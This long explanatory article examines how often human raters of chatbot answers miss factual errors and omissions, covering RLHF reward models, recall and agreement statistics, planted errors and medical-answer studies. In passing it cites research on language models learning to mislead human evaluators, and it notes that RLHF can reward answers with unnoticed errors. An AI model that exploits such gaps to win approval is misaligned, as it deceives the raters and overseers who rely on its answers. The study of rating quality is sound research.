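# How often human raters miss factual errors and omissions in fluent AI answers

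## What raters of AI answers are asked to do

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that can write false statements as fluently as true ones. The companies that build these models pay people to read and judge the answers. These people are called raters, annotators, labelers or evaluators. Companies train models on the judgments, and researchers use them to measure how often models make mistakes, so missing a false statement makes both the training and the measurements less reliable. Raters miss them often. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had raters check chatbot answers to medical questions passage by passage. On average, a rater marked only about one in five of the passages that the study finally counted as containing an error.

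Raters' backgrounds vary, but many are crowdworkers, who take the work through an online platform and usually have no training in the subject of the answer. Cecil and Freedman used medical professionals, students preparing for medical professions and AI researchers. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, described a freelance journalist who rates real, anonymized chats for Outlier, a platform of the data company Scale AI, mostly in half-hour blocks and typically for $17 to $20 an hour. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors at OpenAI read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) described in *People Training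 OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

Language models now do part of this grading. A model prompted to grade another model's answers is called an LLM judge. But Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that benchmarks still need people to establish which answers are right.

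### The forms a rating can take

In the most common format, the rater sees one request with two answers side by side and says which is better, and often by how much. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note explaining why. Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle option for a tie. Much of this detail never reaches the model. Lambert notes that developers have reduced even the eight-point scale to a win or loss before training.

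A rater can also score an answer by itself. On a sample scale in Lambert's book, 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Some projects split the score by attribute. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), three to five people scored each answer on five attributes, and the researchers dropped outlying scores and averaged the rest. Other projects combine scoring with comparison. The raters in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) first score each answer on qualities such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the answers side by side.

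Researchers have to ask raters about errors directly to find out what was wrong with an answer, because a choice or an overall score doesn't show this. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers mark yes or no for each of ten types of fault, including false facts, repetition and refusal to answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had raters say whether an answer contained any flaw and, if it did, describe the flaw in their own words.

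Cecil and Freedman's format takes the most work of these. Their raters first judged the whole answer on a three-point scale, whose middle value meant roughly "mostly accurate". They then went through the answer section by section (about eight sections on average, and up to 27), decided whether each made any claims, and marked the claims as correct, incorrect or in dispute among medical sources. They could separately mark a section for overstating or understating certainty, risk or urgency, and they commented on anything they found inaccurate.

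Training on such judgments usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that can already follow a request, collect raters' choices between its answers, and fit a second model, the reward model, that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. They then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher numbers. If the reward model gives the chosen answer the number *c* and the rejected answer the number *r*, its estimate of the probability that a rater would choose this way is

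1 / (1 + e^−(*c* − *r*)),

and fitting the reward model means pushing this probability up over the whole collection of pairs. Equal numbers give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The rater's reason for choosing appears nowhere in the formula, so a model can earn reward for an answer whose error the rater passed over.

Researchers also use ratings as reference labels in benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test material. They treat these labels as correct when they score a model or an automatic error detector.

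In all these formats, somebody other than the rater decides what a good answer is. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, the researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that they also screened applicants by how often the applicants agreed with them, with 75% as a soft threshold. An instruction guide for the OpenAI contractors in Cox's report describes an excellent response as one that grasps the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and reads as clear, natural and suitably warm. A rater therefore has to weigh accuracy against the other qualities.

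### Four faults in one answer

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that black mould has spread over the tiles of their windowless bathroom. They sprayed the tiles with vinegar an hour ago, it did nothing, and now they want to know how to use bleach. The chatbot replies:

> Household bleach is a mild acid that kills mould on hard surfaces such as tile. Open the bathroom window and put on rubber gloves. Mix one cup of bleach with a gallon of water, wipe the solution over the tiles and leave it for ten minutes. Scrub the grout with a stiff brush, rinse with clean water and dry the wall. After the full half hour of soaking, most of the stain should be gone. Running a fan after each shower helps keep mould away.

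The opening claim is a **factual error**, a false statement about the world, because bleach is alkaline. It would be false whatever the user had written, and Hosking and colleagues told their raters to judge facts independently of the request.

"Open the bathroom window" is an **inconsistency**, a statement that misrepresents the text or request behind the answer. It is sound general advice for working with bleach, and is wrong here only because the user said the bathroom has no window.

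The answer gives two different times for leaving the solution on the tiles, ten minutes in one sentence and half an hour in another. This is a **self-contradiction**, which a rater can spot without knowing which time, if either, is right.

The most dangerous fault is an **omission**, needed information that the answer leaves out. The tiles have vinegar on them, and bleach gives off poisonous chlorine gas when it meets an acid, so the answer should have told the user to rinse the vinegar off first. Saunders and colleagues give a milder example from their own task, summarizing the setting of a story. A model described a medieval kingdom but did not mention that the kingdom was in a video game.

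What a rater needs in order to catch these faults varies. The rater needs some chemistry or a search engine to catch the error about acid, but can catch the one about the window by rereading the request. To notice that the soaking times conflict, the rater only has to remember what the answer said two sentences earlier. A rater who judges the answer one section at a time may still miss the conflict, since ten minutes and half an hour are each plausible alone. The vinegar omission leaves no sentence to check, so the rater has to work out independently what a good answer would have included.

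Not all studies count all four. Hosking and colleagues did not include omission among the ten types they used, and Cecil and Freedman excluded missing information from the section judgments they used to build their error label. A rater in either study who spotted the vinegar problem would have had no proper place to report it.

### From reading to recording

An error appears in the data only if the rater completes every step in a series. An example of such an error is the claim that bleach is an acid.

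The rater has to read the answer. The claim is in the first sentence, which helps, but the half hour of soaking comes near the end, when the rater may have stopped paying attention. Lambert lists giving too much weight to the beginning of an answer among the known biases of preference data. Some raters barely read the answers. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random, ignoring the results, or picked the worst answer on purpose.

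Next, the rater has to doubt the claim. Raters don't look up every clause, so they normally leave a claim unchecked if it doesn't make them suspicious. They can spot some errors without knowing the subject. In an answer in Cecil and Freedman's guidelines about freezing pork to kill a parasite, the required time rises from 6 days at 20°F to 20 days at 5°F, although a colder freezer should not need longer. "Household bleach is a mild acid" contains no such inconsistency, and its confident, textbook-like wording may itself make a rater less suspicious.

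A rater who doubts the claim must then decide whether it is true, from memory or by looking it up. In this case a search takes a minute, but medical claims can take much longer. Cecil and Freedman let raters skip an answer in an unfamiliar area if about ten minutes of searching turned up no reasonable reference. They required at least one trusted source per answer from the students and AI researchers, and none from care providers. An answer has about eight sections, so a rater with one source will often have to judge several claims by what they already believe. Sources may also conflict, as they do on how long the flu virus survives on household surfaces. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, raters see retrieved reference notes next to the answers, which saves them some of this work.

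A rater who finds an error also has to decide whether it matters. Suppose an answer about cleaning tiles calls bleach an acid. A reasonable rater might confirm that bleach is alkaline but dismiss the error because the tiles come clean either way. That would be a mistake, because someone who thinks bleach is an acid has no reason to keep it away from vinegar, which is also an acid. Instructions can encourage this leniency. Cecil and Freedman's guidelines define a correct section as one "sufficiently accurate to share with the patient or caregiver", which leaves the rater to judge how much inaccuracy is tolerable. The medical experts who later reviewed disputed sections had a better option. They could mark a section as containing incorrect information too minor to matter, which records both the error and the opinion that it is trivial.

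Finally, the rater has to record the error, and the format may not allow it. If the rival answer gets the chemistry right but gives no usable instructions, the rater may well prefer the one above, and the data will show a win for an answer with a false first sentence. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often better than the alternative without being correct. On the sample 1-to-5 scale, a clear and mostly useful answer with one false claim has no obvious place, because 4 and 5 both require a correct answer, 2 is for confusing or incomplete answers, and 1 is for incorrect or unhelpful ones.

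Even when a rater records an error under the right category, that judgment can be lost when the ratings are processed. Hosking and colleagues collected four judgments of each answer and kept the most common one for each type of error, so one "yes" and three "no"s became "no". *HelpSteer2-Preference* dropped outlying scores, which could remove a lone low score in the same way. These rules are meant to filter out careless raters, but they will sometimes also discard the judgment of the only rater who looked something up.

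### Errors that raters miss and errors that they discount

A rater may fail to notice that the acid claim is false at the reading, doubting or checking stage, or may notice the error but decide that it doesn't matter. The score can be the same either way, so a 4 could come from someone who believes that bleach is an acid or from a chemist who found the slip unimportant.

Errors that raters don't notice and errors that they notice but discount call for different remedies. More time, better references or a rater who knows the subject might help with unnoticed errors. These will do little about discounting, for which the natural remedy is to change the instructions or the scale. Discounting is also not always a mistake, since a helpful answer with one trivial slip can deserve to rate higher than a flawless but useless one.

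It is hard to tell whether a rater missed an error or noticed it and gave it little weight. Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters mark errors and a different group give overall scores, then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. When an error had little effect, the estimate cannot fully explain why, because the raters giving scores may have missed something that the other group found by working through a list. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct a preference on the spot. If this is right, some raters had no settled view of how much a false sentence should count until somebody asked them.

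A more direct test is to point out the error and ask again. Cecil and Freedman's medical reviewers first judged a passage alone. If they found no error or felt unable to decide, they judged it again after reading earlier raters' comments. A reviewer who changed a verdict from "no error" to "major error" had presumably missed the problem, since someone who noticed it but thought it unimportant would have had no reason to call the passage free of errors. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but wrong comment may lead a reviewer to accept an error that is not there.

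## How missed errors are counted

To say that a rater missed an error, a researcher has to know that the error was there. Suppose first that somebody does know, for every passage of an answer, whether it contains an error. The rater can then catch a real error, miss one, raise a false alarm by marking a correct passage, or rightly leave a correct passage alone. Researchers turn these four counts into rates:

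- recall (or detection rate) = catches / (catches + misses)
- precision = catches / (catches + false alarms)
- false alarm rate = false alarms / all correct passages
- false approval rate = wrong answers accepted as right / all wrong answers

If the rater gives a single verdict on each answer, the false approval rate is 1 minus recall. This doesn't hold when raters mark individual errors and an answer contains several. A rater who marks one error out of three has a recall of 33% on that answer, but has not approved it. A rater can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, and the rejection still counts as correct. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) complain that research on helping people check AI answers has mostly scored the final verdict and paid far less attention to whether the judge found the actual flaw.

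Papers use the term "false positive" in two opposite senses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines the human false positive rate as how often people judge an output correct when it is wrong. Cecil and Freedman use "false positive" for correct text that somebody flags as wrong. A high rate therefore indicates lenient raters in the first paper and overly strict raters in the second.

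### One rater and 1,000 passages

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 passages written by a model, 400 contain an error. One rater reads them all with 21% recall and 87% precision, the averages Cecil and Freedman found for their raters of medical answers.

The rater catches 0.21 × 400 = 84 errors and misses 316. If those 84 catches make up 87% of the rater's marks, there are about 97 marks in all, including about 13 false alarms. The rater therefore reports an error rate just under 10%, although the true rate is 40%. The rater's output alone would not reveal the problem, because nearly nine in ten marks are right.

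Anyone who knew both rates could undo the damage:

true error rate = reported error rate × precision / recall,

which here gives 9.7% × 0.87 / 0.21, or about 40%. In practice recall is the quantity that nobody knows. It may also differ between models, which can spoil comparisons as well as totals. Say a second model makes only 300 errors, but they are easier to spot, and recall on them is 30%. The rater catches 90 errors, against 84 for the first model, and the better model looks slightly worse.

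Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common errors are. The rater above raises false alarms on about 2% of correct passages. If the same rater checks 1,000 passages of which only 40 contain an error, they will catch about 8 errors and raise about 20 false alarms. Their precision drops from 87% to about 29%, although they are no less careful than before.

### Adding more raters

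An obvious remedy is to hire three raters. The effect depends on the rule for combining their marks. For now, we assume that the raters err independently, so one rater's miss doesn't make another's more likely.

If one mark is enough, an error escapes only when all three raters miss it. The chance of that is 0.79³, or about 49%, so recall rises to 51%. If the rule demands a majority, at least two of the three have to catch the error. Writing *p* for the recall of one rater, the chance is

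*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which for *p* = 0.21 is only about 11%. The majority finds roughly half as many errors as one rater working alone.

| Rule | Errors caught, of 400 | False alarms | Precision | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 84 | 13 | 87% | 10% |
| Any of three | 203 | 37 | 85% | 24% |
| Majority of three | 46 | about 1 | 98% | 5% |

The majority rule does remove nearly every false alarm, so it looks excellent if precision is the only measure. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that a majority of three does better than one rater only if *p* is above 50%. The paper also reports this effect in an experiment where undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student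 missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and the miss rate under majority voting rose as group size increased from one to seven. When a quarter or more of the cells were cancerous, individual students did better than chance, and majorities missed fewer cancerous cells than individuals did.

Real raters do not err independently, because some errors are glaring and others are invisible to anyone who hasn't studied the subject. Suppose 100 of the 400 errors are easy ones that each rater catches 60% of the time, and the other 300 are hard ones that each rater catches 8% of the time. One rater still catches 84. But because three raters keep finding the same easy errors, their recall falls to 40% when any rater's mark counts and rises to about 18% under the majority rule. If their misses overlapped completely, both rules would give 21%, the same as a single rater.

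Ten independent raters would together catch about 91% of the errors. With the mixture of easy and hard errors, they catch about 67%, and their false alarms would also add up. Extra raters therefore help, but less than the independent calculation suggests. Raters who know different things should add more than raters who resemble each other.

### Why agreement can look high

Projects often report how often two raters agree, partly because they can measure this without knowing which passages contain errors. But when raters seldom mark errors, agreement is a poor measure of how well they catch them. Two independent raters with the recall and precision used above would agree on about 84% of the 1,000 passages, even though each misses four errors in five. Most of that agreement is on passages that neither rater marked.

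Cecil and Freedman's data are similar. Among 13,217 pairs of judgments of the same passage, both raters said "no error" in 10,859, both said "error" in 313, and they disagreed in 2,045. The raters therefore agreed 85% of the time. But about 10% of the judgments in these pairs were "error", and two people who said "error" at random that often would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). When one rater in a pair marked an error, the other also marked one only 23% of the time.

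Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance. It is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here observed disagreement is 15.5% and expected disagreement is 18.2%, which gives an alpha of about 0.15.

The same thing happens when errors are very common. Pairs of medical reviewers saw only passages where earlier judgments or other evidence pointed to a possible error. They agreed on 81% of the 114 passages, but alpha was only 0.05. Both reviewers said "error" for 90 passages and "no error" for two. With so few passages of one kind, the estimate of alpha is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.27.

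Alpha measures consistency, not correctness. Two raters who mark the same errors and miss the same errors have an alpha of 1.

### Planted errors and natural errors

The arithmetic so far took the total of 400 errors as given. One way to know the total is to insert the errors deliberately. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers took a model's correct solutions, inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into each, and checked by hand that it was the only error. This produced 42 solutions with one known error each, which makes it easy to compute recall overall and for each kind of error.

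Planting errors can be difficult. Recchia and colleagues had a GPT-4 model corrupt worked solutions to mathematics and science problems, reviewed the results by hand, and kept 95. Four of these still reached the right answer despite the corrupted reasoning. Text that was not checked before errors were planted in it may also contain other errors, and a rater who finds one will seem to have raised a false alarm.

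The larger worry is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators judged 164 of 196 faulty programs written by a model to be the work of human students. As a set, though, the model's errors were less varied than the students'. Faults in conditions and at boundaries made up 68% of the model's errors, while 28% of the real students' programs had errors that fitted none of the named categories. A test built from the model's errors would have left out much of this variety.

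In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that planted bugs were harder for people to catch than natural ones, and more severe on average. They paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to confirm that a model trained or prompted to find faults missed each bug in at least one of three tries. Raters had already noticed and reported all the natural bugs during ordinary work, so the difference reflects how those bugs were selected as much as how the planted ones were made.

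Even if every planted error is realistic, overall recall depends on the mix of error types. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers, spread evenly over categories, but acknowledges that real papers may contain far more of some kinds than others. It suggests estimating the mix in real papers by counting the errors the best system finds in each category, then scaling up each count to allow for those it misses. The study did not measure false alarms, because experts would have had to check every extra problem the systems reported.

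One way around this is to measure precision on natural errors and recall on planted ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this for an automatic checker of AI papers, but the same method can be used for human raters. Researchers examined all 316 problems that the checker had reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors, of which the checker found 60%. Neither figure requires knowing the total number of natural errors. The method's weak point is its assumption that recall on planted errors holds for natural ones.

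The alternative is to have experts read everything. Recchia and colleagues did this for 2,383 sentences that models had written about surgery, with two doctors per sentence. Both doctors objected to 598 sentences, and only one objected to another 479, which the researchers classed as ambiguous. The error rate is 25% if the ambiguous sentences are counted as correct and 45% if they are counted as errors. Neither figure includes errors that both doctors missed.

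The number of errors that two readers both missed can be estimated from how much their findings overlap. The mathematician George Pólya proposed that if one reader finds *a* errors, a second finds *b*, and *c* of these are found by both, the total is about *ab*/*c*. The second reader caught a share *c*/*a* of the errors the first one found, and should catch about the same share of all errors. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, provided that the readers work independently and each reader is as likely to catch one error as any other.

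Neither condition is likely to hold for raters. Two independent raters who each catch 84 of 400 errors would have about 18 in common, giving an estimate of 84 × 84 / 18 = 392. This is close to 400 partly by luck, since an overlap of 14 would give 504 and one of 22 would give 321. With the easy and hard errors above, the overlap is about 38 and the estimate falls to 186, less than half of the true number. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate patient numbers from two registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that positive dependence between sources makes the total too low, and recommends using at least three sources. For errors in AI answers, it seems best to remove the false alarms and then treat *ab*/*c* as a lower estimate.

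### Reference labels that depend on who was looking

Having experts check every passage is expensive, so researchers often gather suspected errors from several raters or programs, have experts review those, and treat the rest as correct. This method has long been used to evaluate search engines, where it is called pooling. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) describes its use in TREC, a series of shared tests for search systems. Assessors judged the top documents from the participating systems, and any document outside this pool counted as irrelevant.

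A system that did not contribute to the pool can score too low, because nobody has judged the documents that only it found. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this effect by removing the documents that only one family of systems had found, one family at a time, for six families. Ten pairs of systems changed places in the ranking on one collection, and none did on another. Judging the new documents whenever a new system was added removed all the ranking mistakes.

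Recall looks too high when the pool of known errors in AI answers is incomplete. A rater who catches 84 of 400 errors has a recall of 21%, but if the pool contains only 250 of the 400, including those 84, measured recall rises to 34%. Reference labels can also make recall look too low if experts label correct passages as errors. If the experts had confirmed all 400 real errors but also accepted 100 false ones that the rater had correctly left unflagged, measured recall would be 17%.

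*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a medical example in which the second effect is large. Of 1,000 hypothetical patients, 200 have typhoid. A new test detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. The researcher judges it against an older test, for which these figures are 85% and 15%. The older test is positive for 170 patients with typhoid and 120 without. If the two tests err independently, the new one is also positive for 136 of the first group and 12 of the second, so its apparent recall is 148/290, or 51%, instead of 80%. If the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, the bias shrinks and can reverse.

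Shared mistakes are a particular danger when the reference comes from people looking at the same material. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reports on a commercial system for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth. The system's recall was 92.3% against the consensus of dentists who had read the same X-ray images, but 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that readers had judged without seeing the system's results. A panel that rereads an AI answer without looking anything up is in the same position as the dentists who read the X-rays.

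Cecil and Freedman show how much the choice of reference can affect precision. They first used only the 1,339 passages on which all raters agreed, six of which contained errors. Against this reference, an LLM judge had a precision of 2%. After medical reviewers settled the disputed passages, the same judgments had a precision of 90%, but those judgments had helped to select the passages for review. When the researchers ran the judge nine more times without having reviewers check the newly flagged passages, median precision was 82% and median recall fell from 71% to 67%. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real errors that no expert had checked.

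Rechecking only the disagreements, which doctors call discrepancy analysis, has a poor reputation in medicine. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate a test without a perfect reference, advises against it in most cases because the estimates are biased. An error that every rater missed produces no disagreement, so it never reaches the expert. To guard against this with little extra work, the expert could also check a random sample of unmarked passages. With three independent raters, about 760 passages are unmarked and 197 of them contain an error, so a random hundred should include about 26 with errors.

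### Willingness to mark an error, and the effect of rarity

Two raters with the same knowledge can have very different recall, because one speaks up at the first doubt and the other waits until they are sure. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell errors from correct text. (Medical papers use the same word for recall.) The *criterion* is how much evidence the person wants before saying "error". The usual formulas are

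sensitivity = *z*(recall) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(recall) + *z*(false alarm rate)],

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means reluctance to say "error".

The rater with a recall of 21% and a false alarm rate of 2% has a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a criterion of about 1.4, which means they are very reluctant to mark errors. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, this rater would catch 73% of the errors but also mark 27% of the correct passages, producing about 160 false alarms instead of 13. This calculation is rough because it treats an average over many people as one person and assumes two bell curves of equal width. Still, it suggests that raters with low recall may have some sense of the errors they leave unmarked.

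People are more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Training doesn't eliminate the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff.

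*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "nothing there", a shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation. It compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the misses mainly to people not paying attention.

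It is uncertain how far this effect carries over to reading AI answers, because these experiments used pictures and simple shapes. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because they kept seeing how rare the targets were. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count milder cases as targets. Raters who get no feedback might therefore be less affected than people screening baggage in a laboratory.

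A project that does give raters feedback can choose which examples to give it on. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment with 290 users of a medical labeling platform, which mixes test images in with the unlabeled ones and tells users the right answer for the test images. Among the unlabeled images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabeled images and raised more false alarms. In a separate condition, users gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers averaged these and corrected them for systematic underestimation. With this method, groups of nine had about 3% false alarms and missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for groups giving yes-or-no answers.

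Instructions can presumably also move the criterion. Cecil and Freedman told their LLM judge that factual errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one, which is close to asking it to favor precision over recall.

Rarity also makes planted-error experiments harder to interpret. If half of the texts contain a planted error, raters will soon expect errors and look for them. Raters grading real answers have less reason to look if only one answer in fifty contains an error, so they probably miss a larger share of errors than the experiment suggests.

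## What a second reading finds that the first reader missed

Nobody has a complete list of the errors that chatbots make on their own, so researchers estimate how many a rater missed by rereading the answers or having a model reread them. Cecil and Freedman, whose raters supplied the 21% recall in the worked example above, did both with 541 answers to the kind of questions patients and parents ask about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, wrote 401 of the answers. GPT-4.1 was instructed to include a factual error and wrote the other 140, so the dataset doesn't show how often chatbots err in ordinary use.

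### Raters, a judge and two panels

Twenty raters annotated the answers in the first pass, and 464 answers had at least two raters. GPT-5 then judged the answers one passage at a time, with the question and the rest of the answer as context. For each passage, it had to give a verdict and a reason of one or two sentences.

The researchers next selected 834 passages that showed some sign of a possible error. Raters had disagreed with each other about 402 of these, and only the judge had reported a problem in another 389. In 35 passages GPT-4.1 had apparently planted an error that nobody reported, and in the remaining eight the raters had marked an error that the judge did not report.

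Two panels reviewed the conflicting evidence on these passages and decided whether each contained an error. One panel had 21 medical experts from a pool of general practitioners, who were paid $130 an hour and answered from what they already knew. The other had 156 fact-checkers, who were paid about $30 an hour and had to find a trustworthy source and copy out the relevant sentences. The medical experts confirmed an error in 692 of the 834 passages, and the fact-checkers in 596. In 35% of their initial judgments, the medical experts saw a mistake serious enough to hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

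| Who marked the errors | Recall (medical experts' verdicts) | Precision (medical experts' verdicts) | Recall (fact-checkers' verdicts) | Precision (fact-checkers' verdicts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass rater | 21% | 87% | 20% | 75% |
| LLM judge | 71% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Raters of every background had low recall. The judge did far better but still missed between 20% and 30% of the known errors, including some that raters caught. Unlike the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash was not used to choose the passages for review. Its median recall was 59% on the medical experts' verdicts and 65% on the fact-checkers'.

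The judge's precision was 2% when measured against the raters' unanimous labels. It found five of the six errors that the raters agreed on, so it must also have marked at least about 200 passages that every rater accepted. The panels upheld most of those marks, though anyone who trusted the raters would have discarded the judge.

Cecil and Freedman also compared the share of wrong passages in each answer with the raters' average score for the whole answer. The correlation was −0.39, where −1 would mean that scores fell in a straight line as the share of wrong passages rose. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible score contained at least one error, and in several, more than half of the passages were wrong. When an answer had only one or two passages and all of them were wrong, the most common score was "fully accurate". This is a worry for RLHF, which usually relies on judgments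 of whole answers.

### Were the second readers right?

The medical experts could revise a "no error" or undecided verdict after reading comments from the raters and the judge, so their review was not blind. They were told to assume that the comments were correct. After this second look, the share of verdicts reporting an error rose from 65% to 85%. Passages that the experts had wanted to research before deciding account for 12 points of the rise, and passages they had called correct account for the other 8.

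Some of these changes look like real discoveries. One answer listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. A medical expert saw nothing wrong until they read the judge's comment that ulcerative colitis, which affects the colon, doesn't usually cause them. The expert then agreed, explaining that the body absorbs fat much further up the gut, and called the error major.

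But a second reader's wrong comment can also persuade a rater to abandon a correct judgment. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by asking PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims among them that they already knew to be true or false. The specialists first judged these alone, then saw another AI agent's verdict and reasons. The published percentages imply that the agent disagreed with a correct specialist on 23 claims, and the specialist switched to the wrong answer on 4 of them. The agent disagreed with a mistaken specialist on 40 claims, and the specialist accepted the correction on 32.

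If medical experts behave similarly, most of the changed verdicts in Cecil and Freedman's study are sound. Even if none were, the main result would hold. Excluding every error that the experts accepted only after reading comments, while still crediting the raters with all their catches, would raise the raters' recall from 21% to roughly 27%. This isn't quite a worst case, because the experts could go back and change their first verdicts, and they knew from the start that earlier reviewers had noticed problems.

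Another objection is that the panels counted errors the raters weren't asked to find. Under their guidelines, the raters didn't have to verify references, but the medical experts' instructions included a nonexistent publication as an example of a minor error. About a fifth of the passages in which the experts confirmed an error had a comment about citations. Recall would still be below 40% if all of these passages were dropped too, again with the raters keeping credit for every error they caught.

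The panelists also disagreed with one another. Pairs of medical experts agreed barely more often than they would by chance, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 137 of 203 passages. The two panels' verdicts matched 73% of the time. In one case, an answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major clinics and concluded, probably wrongly, that the chatbot had made it up. A medical expert knew it as a possible complication.

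With this much disagreement, the label on any single passage is not very reliable. The overall recall is more reliable because it was nearly the same for both panels (21% and 20%). But the panels read the same comments, so they could have made some of the same mistakes.

All of these problems could make the raters look worse than they are, but the choice of passages could make them look better. Apart from the 35 passages with an apparent planted error, nobody reviewed a passage that both the raters and the judge had accepted, so any errors left there count as correct text. The judge missed errors that raters found, so there are presumably others that both missed. I would not put much weight on the exact figure of one in five, but it seems very likely that a single rater missed most of the errors.

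### Errors in other published labels

Cecil and Freedman ran the same judge on MedExpert, a dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health in which annotators had marked factual errors. They gave medical experts 124 passages on which the judge and the published labels disagreed. The judge had flagged an error missing from the labels in 65 passages, and the experts confirmed 51 of these errors (78%). The labels marked an error that the judge had not flagged in the other 59, and the experts confirmed 32.

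Some of the 51 are serious. One answer said mild bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that draws fluid from the womb, but such bleeding is a reason to call a doctor. Others hardly matter, such as a claim that patients lie with their feet in stirrups during the test. MedExpert's annotators were concerned with clinical harm and may have ignored such slips on purpose, so Cecil and Freedman don't present the exercise as an audit of MedExpert by its own standards. The exercise also can't give a recall figure, because the experts saw only a subset of disputed passages.

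Summaries offer a cleaner test, because a reader can check them against the source text without outside knowledge. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked part of DeFacto, a dataset of summaries with human explanations of their inconsistencies. They first separated the existing explanations into 1,627 individual errors. They then prompted a model to suggest as many further errors as possible and reviewed its suggestions themselves, which raised the total to 2,131. Of 500 summaries labeled consistent in DeFacto, 128 contained an inconsistency.

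Here too, a model helped the second readers, and usually only one of them judged each summary. They dropped 181 summaries because they couldn't tell whether a suggestion was a real error. On the 150 summaries that two people checked, agreement was 88%. DeFacto's explanations were meant to help correct summaries, and an incomplete list is still useful for that, so the gaps matter mainly when someone reuses the labels to score an error detector.

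High agreement between the first readers does not mean they caught every error. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) paid three freelancers to check 96 model-written summaries of short stories, sentence by sentence. The freelancers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance), and found inconsistencies in 35 summaries. Three of the researchers then read every summary and argued until they agreed. Separately, a new group of freelancers judged the summaries after reading possible errors suggested by GPT-4.

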